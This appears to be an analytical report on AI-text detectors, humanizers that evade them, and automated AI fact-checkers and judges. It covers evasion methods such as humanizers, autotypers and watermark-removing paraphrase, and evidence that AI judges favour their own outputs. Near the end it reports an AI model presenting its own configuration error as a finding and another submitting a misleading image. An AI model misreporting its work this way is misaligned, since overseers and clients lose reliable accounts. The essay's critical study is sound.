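In the FTC's announcement of the settlement, Chris Mufarrige, who directed its consumer protection bureau, said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison may be unfair. If the 53% refers only to AI-generated text, as it does in the FTC's published analysis, the detector missed 47% of such text. A coin toss would miss about as much, but it would also flag half of all human writing, and the FTC's summary gives no false positive rate for Workado. Writers therefore can't use the 53% figure to estimate their risk of a false accusation.

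FTC commissioners approved the final order against Workado 3–0 in August 2025. The company may not make claims about the effectiveness of any AI detector, including those for images and video, unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence, describe it on its website within a day of making a claim, and email eligible customers about the settlement. It must report to the FTC on its compliance one year after the order and annually for three more years. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, and each violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

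None of the order's nine provisions requires payment to customers or to people whose writing the detector misjudged. Mufarrige named two injured groups, consumers who trusted the product and honest competitors who lose business to misleading claims. Honest advertising should help a college estimate *p*, but it doesn't make the college or the seller bear more of *C*.

### Accusations against professional writers

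*C* can be large in publishing. In November 2026 the British literary agent Sara O'Keefe dropped Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, had already sold in several countries. O'Keefe explained why in a letter to colleagues, which the publishing commentator Kathleen Schmidt reposted in full. O'Keefe had run portions of the book through two detectors, Grammarly's and Winston, and both rated them human-written. A British publisher then ran the book through Pangram, which indicated AI-generated text. O'Connor Mertens had shown O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of plans. O'Keefe suspended all deals for the book and began unwinding those already agreed, apparently on the day the publisher called. O'Connor Mertens denies using AI to write the novel (The Bookseller, *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*).

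Pangram does better in tests than most of its competitors, so O'Keefe had reason to give its result more weight than the other two. The publisher's *M* is also larger than a college's. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), a blog essay, points out that American copyright doesn't protect machine-generated material without sufficient human authorship, so a publisher could pay a large sum for a book that others are free to copy. If *M* were 10 and *C* 20, a probability of 67% would justify acting even for someone who counted the author's losses in full. But nobody seems to have estimated a probability, and the author had no hearing like the one Newby won in court.

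Offering a book to many publishers can also increase the risk of a false flag. If 14 bidders each used a different detector with a 1% false positive rate, and the detectors' errors were independent, a human-written book would have a 13% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁴). If they all used the same detector, the chance would stay at 1%, but a false flag would appear in all 14 bidders' results.

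Detectors played a smaller part in some other disputes. Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Dallas, lost a book deal worth over $2 million after an editor accused him of using AI for parts of his novel, according to KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026). He offered time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages as proof of authorship. According to SmarterArticles, his agency indicated that parts of his account had changed and that it could no longer substantiate what he had told it.

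In March the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and stopped selling it in Britain. Pangram attributed about 78% of the text to AI, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *WIRED* report. Ballard denies writing with AI and says an editor used it on an earlier, self-published version. In answer to writers who feared that Hachette had acted on thin evidence, the publishing reporter Jane Friedman points out that the suspicion started with readers who had analysed the prose.

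Some institutions have stood by accused authors. Jamir Nazir's story, one of the winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, scored 100% on the AI detector Pangram. The prize's organisers and *Granta*, which published the story, defended it by saying that detectors are imperfect, but the organisers also began reviewing their selection process.

A publisher's support for an accused author can prove premature. Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian novelist, denied using AI to write a prize-winning book, and in September his Canadian and French publishers backed him, as Stargardter and Cheng (2026) reported in *Canadian and French publishers stand by author accused of using AI*. A month later the Canadian publisher, Boréal, cut ties with him after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties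 with author over alleged AI use* (2026). Boréal said it could not establish exactly how he had used AI. Such disputes can't be counted as false positives, because in most of them outsiders don't know who wrote the text.

People can also lose smaller jobs over a false accusation, and these losses rarely make the news. NPR interviewed Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, for *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). A prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, then hired someone else. The client says they chose based on experience and fit, but McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. She now avoids em dashes and certain words on every job, whether or not anyone scans her work, and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose.

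An honest writer has no sure way to prove authorship. Several companies sell software that records typing and revisions, but Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told *WIRED* that a user could retype AI text by hand or have a program fake the keystrokes. The novelist Andrea Bartz writes in *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?* that many "made by human" certificates rely on the author's word. She says *Shy Girl*'s author could in theory have put the Authors Guild's "Human Authored" stamp on the cover.

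The Guild advises publishers never to cancel a contract or pull a book based only on accusations or detector results, and considers doing so a material breach of contract. If courts agreed, publishers would bear much more of *C* than colleges do, but an author whose book is still out on submission has no publishing contract to enforce. Neil Clarke, editor of the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, would limit *C* differently. He told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." A quiet rejection protects the writer's reputation, but a writer who is never told about the flag can't contest it.

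### Universities that switched detection off

Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023 after calculating that it would wrongly flag hundreds of papers a year, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*. The Cape Times' *UCT discontinues AI detection tools including Turnitin's AI Score* (2025) reported that the University of Cape Town announced in July 2025 that it would stop using AI detectors, with its deputy vice-chancellor citing both false positives and false negatives. Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) told students that detection would end on all its campuses on 1 January 2026, to foster "trust and clarity". The University of the Free State in South Africa dropped AI detection across all faculties from July 2026, citing growing evidence that detectors cannot consistently tell human from machine writing (du Toit, 2026). That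 claim is too broad for the best commercial detectors of 2026, but it is fairer to Turnitin's, which the independent tests did not include.

Universities also drop Turnitin's tools for reasons other than accuracy. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) lists budget, privacy and equity alongside doubts about how well the software works. Arcadia University, in Pennsylvania, let its contract for AI detection lapse in June 2026, mainly because new terms gave Turnitin a perpetual licence to use student papers in developing products, including AI. The University of Southampton objects to similar terms in its *Announcement of moving away from Turnitin*. Students would also have borne the burden of these terms, and here the universities did act on their behalf.

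According to Davis, a third of Washington State University's hearing-board cases about AI use from 2023 to 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted no evidence except a detector result. The figure shows how often staff treated a score as proof, although the university already prohibited this. It isn't an error rate, because some of those students may have used AI.

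Turnitin advises against using its detector to accuse students, according to the ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. Steptoe similarly advises universities to treat a flag as a lead to follow up with the student. This is the usual defence of detectors, and the arithmetic of *C* and *M* supports it, since questioning a student does less harm than charging one. But the advice leaves the seller with little responsibility for what happens after the scan, and Washington State's experience suggests that not every instructor will follow a written rule.

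Some of the university's teachers did follow it, and they objected to losing the tool in the middle of a semester. In *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), a post on the faculty senate's forum, they said they used a flag as a prompt to compare a submission with the student's earlier writing. They asked what data supported the reports of student distress, and argued that much of the case for cancellation was based on uses the university had already banned.

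Honest students also lose something when detection ends. Turnitin argues in THE Journal's *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025) that concealed AI use makes original work harder to verify and harms learning. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but undetected cheating does disadvantage other students when they compete for grades or places. Accusations also continue without the software. Davis cites research finding that even expert readers wrongly flagged 4% or more of human texts, a higher rate than Turnitin claims for its detector. For that reason, Washington State doesn't accept suspicion alone as grounds for a finding.

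Davis wants instructors to redesign their assessments so that AI can't complete them, and the Free State is moving towards oral and practical work. These changes avoid the choice between making false accusations and missing AI use, but they take more staff time. According to the forum post, some online and writing-heavy courses can't make the change.

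## Can AI text be disguised from detectors?

The best detectors catch almost everything that a chatbot writes from a simple prompt. Writers who expect a scan can change the text first, often with a humanizer. In some tests, leading detectors missed nearly all of the changed text, but in others the same detectors performed well. Researchers disagree about whether any detector, however good, must eventually fail.

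### A limit on every detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on detection that depends only on how much human and AI writing differ, as measured by total variation (TV). For any set of texts, such as all essays containing a certain phrase, there is a probability that a human text falls in the set and a probability that an AI text does. TV is the largest gap between these two probabilities over all possible sets. It is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if their writing never overlaps.

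AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance as the chance that it gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In a study by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers scored about 0.7.

The texts that a detector flags are themselves a set, so its catch rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging the highest possible catch rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

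AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. For a school to catch 90% of AI essays while flagging only 1% of human ones, TV must be at least 0.89.

The pessimistic conclusion also assumes that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found some support for this in the GPT-2 family, where larger models came closer to human text, though they could estimate TV only on a much simplified version of the text. Far stronger models now exist, and their ordinary prose is still easy to recognise. Pangram made no errors on the human and plainly prompted passages in Epoch AI's 2026 test, which is possible only if TV for that kind of writing is close to 1. Better models can imitate people more closely when a user asks them to, but they evidently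 don't do so by default.

### More text makes small differences visible

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a checker can often look at more than one passage. If a phrase appears in 55% of AI passages and 45% of human ones, a detector that looks for it in a single passage has an AUROC of only 0.55. Counting how many of 100 independent passages from the same source contain the phrase raises the AUROC to about 0.92, because chance variation largely averages out.

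The total variation (TV) distance between two collections of texts approaches 1 as the collections grow, if there is any difference between single texts. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that the number of samples needed for detection grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV distance roughly quadruples the amount of text needed. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still did better on longer texts.

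The two results are compatible because Chakraborty and colleagues use the same formula as Sadasivan and colleagues, but apply it to the total variation distance between whole collections of texts instead of single texts. Their basic result assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source, either human or AI. They extend it to passages that depend on one another, like the sentences of an essay, and find that detection then takes more text. If human and AI writing had exactly the same distribution, no amount of text would be enough, but they consider this unlikely because people write so differently from one another.

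Which result matters more in practice depends on how much text the checker can collect. A social network that suspects an account of being a bot may have thousands of its posts, but a teacher usually has one essay. Pooling a student's essays from a whole term would help only if the student had used AI for most of them. A single AI-written essay would be hidden among the honest ones.

### Imitated styles and humanized text

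Epoch AI also had its three models write in the style of particular authors. Pangram missed 10% of these passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The detectors missed only 1% to 5% of the fiction but 24% to 29% of the scientific writing. For the worst combination of model and subject, Pangram missed 16 of 33 passages. Scientific prose follows strict conventions, which probably leaves less room for human and AI writing to differ.

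Some of these misses were "mixed" verdicts, which Epoch AI counted as misses because AI had written the whole passage. Counting them as catches lowers Pangram's miss rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%. In this test, doing so would not have added any false positives, because neither detector called any human passage "mixed". But in the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied, some human writing did get that label.

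In 2025, Jabarian and Imas ran all their AI passages through a commercial humanizer. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages and missed only slightly more of the short ones. Originality.ai missed about 5% of longer texts and up to 21% of shorter ones, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. A college comparing the three products on unaltered text would have had little warning of so large a gap.

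Pangram did much worse in a newer test with a different humanizer, Undetectable AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* used Gemini to rewrite or replace 642 scientific abstracts, three times each. Before humanizing, Pangram missed 14% to 19% of the resulting abstracts and GPTZero missed 38% to 44%. After humanizing, both missed at least 96%. The humanizer, length and subject all differed from 2025, and scientific writing was already the hardest kind in Epoch AI's test, so the contrast doesn't necessarily mean that Pangram got worse.

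Results for the same humanizer also vary. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard that runs 11 humanizers on the same 33 texts and scores the output with seven commercial detectors. On average, the detectors gave Undetectable AI's output a 13% probability of being human, the lowest of the 11, compared with 96% for the most successful tool. The detectors may have become better at identifying Undetectable AI's output since the earlier test, or its earlier success may have depended on the kind of text or the settings. Humanizers are another credence good, because a student who pays for one cannot reliably know whether it will work on the detector that the college currently uses.

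Humanizers also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived the rewriting. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, but the tools still altered a number or name in 11% to 58% of documents. These ranges are rough because only 20 of the texts contained a detail to check. The tools that evaded detection best did not clearly alter the most details.

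Humanized text that one detector misses may still be detectable. The 2023 limit applies to the best possible detector, and existing products may fall well short of that. On humanized versions of American government texts, Wang and colleagues found that four established detectors had AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.69, while a general-purpose AI model asked who wrote the text reached 0.86. At a 5% false positive rate, the model caught 57% of the humanized texts, so the total variation distance (TV) between the human and humanized texts must have been at least about 0.5. A college still couldn't use the model, because at its standard threshold it labeled 24% of the human originals AI-written.

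Experienced people may recognise disguised AI text better than automatic detectors do, though few colleges have a panel of such readers. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, a group of expert readers still recognised AI articles that the researchers had humanized, while many automatic detectors did much worse on them.

### Firms that sell to both sides

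*Triospect* (2026) lists 16 commercial humanizers. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) studied 19 humanizing and paraphrasing tools and found that many existing detectors failed on the tools' output. All three authors work for Pangram, and the paper also presents a detector they trained to catch humanized text, so the study is also an argument for their product. But humanizers are in demand. When *DAMAGE* appeared, they were two of the four most popular writing tools in OpenAI's store of customised chatbots.

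Some of the demand comes from students who haven't cheated but fear being falsely flagged. According to the Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* story, even honest students often pay $10 to $20 a month for tools that scan their work and reword whatever looks like AI.

Some students buy AI detection scores from resellers. Moorhouse and Jia (2026), in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, report that sellers on e-commerce sites charge a few dollars for a report from the same restricted product that a student's university uses. Some students buy several reports on one essay and revise it between reports. Sellers often raise prices during assessment periods. Moorhouse and Jia teach in Hong Kong and have no figures for the size of this market, but they saw many vendors and heard from students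 and colleagues that the practice is becoming common. Some customers complain that the product stored their drafts and later flagged the final essay as plagiarism.

Detector and humanizer sellers help each other's sales. When a college buys a detector, its students have a reason to buy a humanizer or a detection score. As humanizers spread, older detectors miss more AI text, so the college has a reason to pay for a new detector that claims to catch humanized text. The new detector makes existing humanizers less useful, so their makers can sell an update. Both kinds of seller can do well while colleges and students spend more for roughly the same level of detection.

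A company that sells tools for both detecting and disguising AI text can earn money from each. Grammarly's Authorship tool for professors analyses a document's version history for signs of AI misconduct. The same app can write text for students, humanize it, and replace phrases that might set off a detector, according to the Oman Observer. In June 2026, Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, announced that it was buying GPTZero, according to BetaKit's *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero*. Its head of education, Jenny Maxwell, described the race between detection and evasion as "ultimately, a dead end" that same month.

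Superhuman reasonably argues that combining GPTZero's knowledge of AI writing with its own knowledge of how 40 million daily users write could give a more reliable picture of how a text came about. A company that watches a document being written has better evidence than one that sees only the final version. In *'We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet'*, a profile in *Fortune*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes GPTZero as a $30 million business and reports that its founders were never opposed to AI writing as such.

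But the owner now has a conflict of interest, since a better detector makes its rewriting tools less attractive to students who want to avoid being flagged. The company could also secretly give its own tools an advantage, for example by training the detector less on their output. None of the sources offers evidence that it has done so. Outsiders could check by running text from Superhuman's rewriting tools and from its competitors' through GPTZero and comparing how often it fails to detect each.

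### The people who get caught

If humanizers work, a detector will mostly catch students who didn't try to hide anything. Suppose a college scans 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000. Students ran 400 of those 1,000 through a humanizer. Another 1,000 students wrote their own essays and had AI improve the wording, which the college allows.

| Essays | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
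| AI-written, unaltered | 600 | 99% | 594 |
| AI-written, humanized | 400 | 4% | 16 |
| Student's own, AI-polished | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Student's own, no AI | 8,000 | 0.1% | 8 |

Humanized essays, which are written by AI and then disguised, make up 40% of the AI-written essays but less than 3% of those the detector catches (16 of 610). Students who followed the rules receive 408 of the 1,018 flags, and almost all of them used AI only for polishing. Students who used AI only for polishing are ten times as likely to be flagged as those who submitted humanized essays.

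The 4% and 40% are close to GPTZero's results in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, where it flagged 38% to 49% of abstracts that Gemini had reworded. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them. Gemini's edits went further than correcting grammar, so 40% may be too high for a student who only fixes mistakes. The result for humanized essays depends on the tool. If the detector caught 90% of them, as Pangram might with the humanizer tested in 2025, they would make up 38% of the AI-written essays caught, and the selection effect would nearly disappear.

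Suppose next that the college announces harsher penalties and half of the 600 careless students start using humanizers. Flags fall from 1,018 to 733. The college might conclude that cheating has dropped by more than a quarter, although AI still wrote 1,000 essays. The share of flagged essays that AI wrote also drops, from 60% to 44%, so each flag is weaker evidence of cheating than before. A larger share of the harsher penalties would then fall on students who had followed the rules.

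Using a humanizer doesn't prove that a student cheated, because many honest students buy one to avoid being falsely flagged. Nobody knows how many essays in real courses have been through a humanizer, so the size of humanizers' effect on detection there is uncertain.

### Watermarks and stored outputs

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI developer builds into its model's choice of words. Anyone with the right software can look for it. Because the developer adds the pattern deliberately, a watermarked text can be easy to identify even if its style is perfectly human, and in that case the 2023 limit doesn't prevent detection. According to Sadasivan and colleagues, one early scheme detected 99.8% of unaltered AI text with a 1% false positive rate.

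The main difficulty with watermarking is that developers must cooperate. If one major company refuses, people who want unmarked text can use its model, and a developer that adds a watermark when others don't may lose those customers. Rewriting the text can also remove the watermark. In Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments, repeated automatic paraphrasing cut the detection rate for a watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%, while human raters judged that about 70% of the paraphrased passages preserved the content well. *DAMAGE* found that paraphrasing also sharply reduced detection of SynthID, Google's text watermark.

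Watermarks can also lead to false accusations. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an outsider could learn enough about one scheme to make human writing appear watermarked, which made the detector misleading. A watermark also shows only that a model chose the words, so a teacher can't tell from it whether the student asked for a whole essay or for help with the English.

A developer could instead store everything its model writes and let teachers search for a match. This needs no hidden pattern, but the developer would have to keep its users' conversations, including very private ones. Sadasivan and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of such a system from 100% to below 60%, and that attackers could make it flag human work too. Both approaches would probably catch the same careless students whom text detectors already catch.

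### Records of the writing process

Schools can use records of how a student wrote an essay without help from AI developers. A version history can show that a text grew over several days or that 1,000 words appeared at once. The student has to cooperate by working in software that keeps a record and letting someone inspect it. This reduces the student's privacy, because the record contains every false start, and it takes staff time. Students who draft on paper or in another program may have little to show.

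Sellers have responded with autotypers, programs that enter AI text into a document at a human pace and add fake typing errors and revisions. A plausible revision history is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it was a few years ago. It can still help a falsely flagged student, especially alongside notes and early drafts that fit the final argument. A missing history is poor evidence of guilt, since students may lack one for many innocent reasons.

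*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* recommends that colleges consider a flag only together with drafts, revision histories, any AI use the student disclosed, and the student's explanation of the work. The explanation is probably the hardest of these to fake with software, because a student preparing for questions about an essay that a chatbot wrote has to learn some of the material. Questioning all 1,018 flagged students in the example for 15 minutes each would take about 255 hours of staff time and would miss 384 of the 400 students who had used a humanizer.

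## Can fact-checking services be trusted to catch AI errors?

AI models still make up references and misreport their sources. Software now catches many of these errors, but it is often an AI model too, sometimes from the same company as the model it checks. Several firms that publish error rates also sell products for reducing them. Their figures can still be right, but readers need to know how each firm got them.

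### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the FTC's case against Workado, the company that overstated the accuracy of its AI detector. The chatbot answers: "The FTC finalised an order against Workado in August 2025. It lasts 20 years and makes the company refund its customers." The date and the 20 years are right, but the order requires no refunds. An automated checker would typically handle the answer in four steps:

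1. **Split.** A model turns the answer into separate claims: the FTC finalised the order in August 2025, the order lasts 20 years, and the order requires refunds. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "it" must become "the FTC's order against Workado". If the model leaves the pronoun in, the next step may look up the wrong order.
2. **Retrieve.** The software searches the web or a database for passages about each claim. It may find an article about another company that did pay refunds, or a page that copied the same mistake from a chatbot.
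3. **Judge.** A model compares each claim with the passages and labels it supported, contradicted or unverified. Workado must email eligible customers about the settlement, and a careless judge could take that for a refund. A careful judge has to read all nine provisions and notice that none of them mentions payment.
4. **Combine.** The software reports that two of the three claims are supported, or flags the whole answer because one isn't. It checks only what the answer contains, so an answer that misleads by leaving something out can pass.

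A fact-checker catches a false claim only if it splits the text into claims correctly, retrieves the right evidence, and judges the claim correctly against that evidence. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the checker catches 0.95³, or about 86%, of false claims. Perfect judgment would raise that only to about 90%, because errors in splitting and retrieval would remain.

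### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

Legal publishers' research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant cases and statutes and a model then writes an answer based on them. In 2023, sellers claimed that this method eliminated or avoided hallucinations (false or invented statements by a model), and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations.

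Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested these advertising claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered their study design in advance, which stopped them from choosing the most striking analysis afterwards. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. That was less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose chatbot they used for comparison, but far more often than the advertisements had promised.

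The researchers also counted an answer as a hallucination if it cited a real case that didn't support the point. A tool can therefore cite only real cases and still score badly. Lawyers may find this kind of error harder to spot than an invented case, because looking up the name turns up a real judgment. The products have changed since 2024, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

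LexisNexis used the study to advertise Lexis+ AI, announcing that it gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. But in the same study, every tool tested hallucinated at least 17% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with LexisNexis's own guarantee.

### Vendors that left the Vals tests

Vals AI, an American company that tests AI products, has since run two larger comparisons. The first, from February 2025, tested four legal AI tools and a control group of lawyers on seven tasks, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that Vals AI's own automated platform graded the answers blind against reference answers. Harvey came first overall and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel second.

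The second comparison, from October 2025, was closer to the Stanford study because it covered legal research. Vals put 200 questions about US law to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. LawSites (2025) reported that the legal tools and ChatGPT were more accurate than the lawyers, and that Counsel Stack did best. This is evidence of progress, but it doesn't update the 17% to 33% range, because Vals tested different products with different questions and scoring.

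Vendors could withdraw before Vals published their results, and some did. Vals evaluated Lexis+ AI for the February report, but LexisNexis withdrew it from the published sections. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI benchmarking* predicted that people would, "rightly or wrongly", read the withdrawal as a damning comment on the product's results.

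Vendors had signed up for the legal research part that Vals originally planned for its February report, but they dropped out once research became a separate study, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't opt in and gave no reason. vLex, a third large legal publisher, agreed to take part in the separate study but withdrew before publication. Its spokesperson told LawSites that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools and that vLex would be open to future studies that suited its product. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor had taken part and then not wanted its results made public.

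vLex's reason may be genuine, since a test can suit one product better than another. But a vendor that can leave after the test has begun risks little by joining. If it does well, it can advertise the result, as Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* does with CoCounsel's lead in document summarisation. If it does badly, it can keep the result private. A law firm reading the October report learns how three smaller companies and ChatGPT performed, and nothing about the three largest research platforms, one of which it probably already pays for.

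Vals could have stopped vendors from withdrawing after they saw their results by making them commit to publication before the test, though fewer might have joined. Even a short note on how many had done so would have helped readers.

### Checkers that share the writer's mistakes

Automated grading of the kind Vals uses is now normal. According to international guidance for outside evaluators, summarised in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a large language model often does the scoring. A few companies make the strongest models, so a checker that wants to grade with the best model may have to rent it from a company whose output it checks.

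The developer doesn't need to interfere for this to cause problems. Two models trained on similar text may believe the same false things, and a judge won't object to a false claim that it believes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that they would expect from each model's accuracy alone:

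similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts, and 1 means they always agree. In the next part of the study, AI judges graded other models. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, graded 38 models on about 8,700 questions each. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. More capable models also made more similar mistakes. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in this study, so if that trend has continued, they share more of their errors.

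Shared errors reduce the value of a second check. Suppose that two checkers each miss a share *q* of false claims, and that the correlation between their misses is *r*. The share that both miss is

*q*² + *rq*(1 − *q*).

The table applies this to 1,000 false claims when each checker misses 20%. One checker alone would miss 200.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both checkers | Extra errors caught by the second |
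|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 40 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 |

A less accurate second checker can be the better choice if it makes different mistakes from the first. A second checker that misses 40% of false claims would leave 80 of the 1,000 false claims undetected if its misses were independent of the first checker's. One that misses only 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first checker's, would leave 120. For legal citations, a plain database search for whether a case exists may therefore add more than a check by another leading chatbot, though it won't show whether the case supports the argument.

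### Do AI judges favour their own work?

Several studies find that AI judges rate their own answers too highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own, and compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank a panel of outside judges gave it. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the panel did, even models whose answers rarely came first. Models also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, so a developer's older model is not a neutral judge of its newer one.

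Hiding the models' names doesn't remove this bias. In the same study, revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%. Removing the scoring criteria didn't weaken it either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on answers about images, with or without a reference answer, though GPT-4o's was relatively low. Among judges built on the Qwen models, 9 of 12 pairings showed a preference for a related model.

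These results could reflect the judges' limited ability rather than a bias toward their own answers. A model that can't solve a problem will often miss the error in its own solution, and it might just as easily miss one in another model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested this by comparing each judge's preference for its own answers with its preference for those of models with similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, most of the apparent self-preference disappeared. It fell from 54.1% to 20.0% for Qwen2.5-72B, and to zero or below for 5 of the 11 models. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of the 11 still showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by comparing answers of nearly equal quality.

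AI judges probably favour outputs from their own model family, but less than early measurements implied. A judge may also miss an error because it can't solve the problem itself. Either way, the error reaches the publisher or law firm relying on the checker, but the remedy differs. If the judge can't solve the problem, a stronger judge or a good source document should help, even if the judge comes from the same developer. If it favours its own family's way of writing or reasoning, the checker needs a judge from a different developer.

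The strongest current models also misjudge their own work on realistic tasks. Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A checker built on such a model might wrongly tell a client to replace a good human draft.

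*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes another error, from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, and it set their output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An automated evaluator that did this in an audit would blame the audited party for the evaluator's own mistake.

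The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, on how well AI agents do freelance jobs, considered whether an AI judge could replace its human ones. The centre built an agent that opens the finished files as a client would and decides whether the client would accept them, but concluded that human judges were still necessary. In one job, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that could easily have misled a hasty judge. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

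Human checking is slow and expensive, so most firms will probably use people for a sample and software for the rest. The sample should include claims that the software passed, because reviewing only the claims it flagged would reveal its false alarms but not the errors it missed.

### Invented citations as advertising

In January 2026, GPTZero announced that its Hallucination Check tool had found at least 100 invented citations in the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). A month earlier, the same tool had found 50 in papers under review for another conference. *Fortune* covered the NeurIPS story under a headline that mentioned more than 100 hallucinated citations (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*).

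The announcement advertised a product, but its finding is easy to verify. Anyone can look up a listed reference to see whether the work exists, whereas nobody can check a detector's score for an essay that way. GPTZero's commercial motive is therefore a weak reason to doubt the 100 citations, but a better reason to ask how many real references the tool flagged by mistake and how many invented ones it missed. A list of confirmed inventions shows neither figure, and a conference organiser would need both to decide whether to buy the tool.

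Reports put the number of NeurIPS papers with invented references at 51 or 53, or about 1.1% of those accepted. If the average paper had 50 references, the 100 invented ones were about one in 2,400. NeurIPS replied that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. That is fair, but an invented reference suggests that the authors hadn't read everything they cited, and the conference's reviewers missed all of them.

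A company that checks many conferences for errors will naturally publicise the ones where it found the most. This can mislead readers even if every announcement is accurate, because they hear about the worst conferences and judge the rest by them. Academic researchers have a similar incentive, since striking error rates get more attention, but they don't usually sell error-checking services.

### NewsGuard's customers

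NewsGuard publishes how often chatbots repeat false claims, and it sells chatbot makers custom testing and access to its database of such claims. These sales could distort the ratings without anyone at NewsGuard acting dishonestly. Suppose that an audit uses ten false claims, eight of which are in the database, and that two chatbots each fail on 30% of prompts. One developer buys a licence, and its chatbot's failure rate on the eight claims drops to 5%. Its overall failure rate becomes

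(8 × 5% + 2 × 30%) / 10 = 10%.

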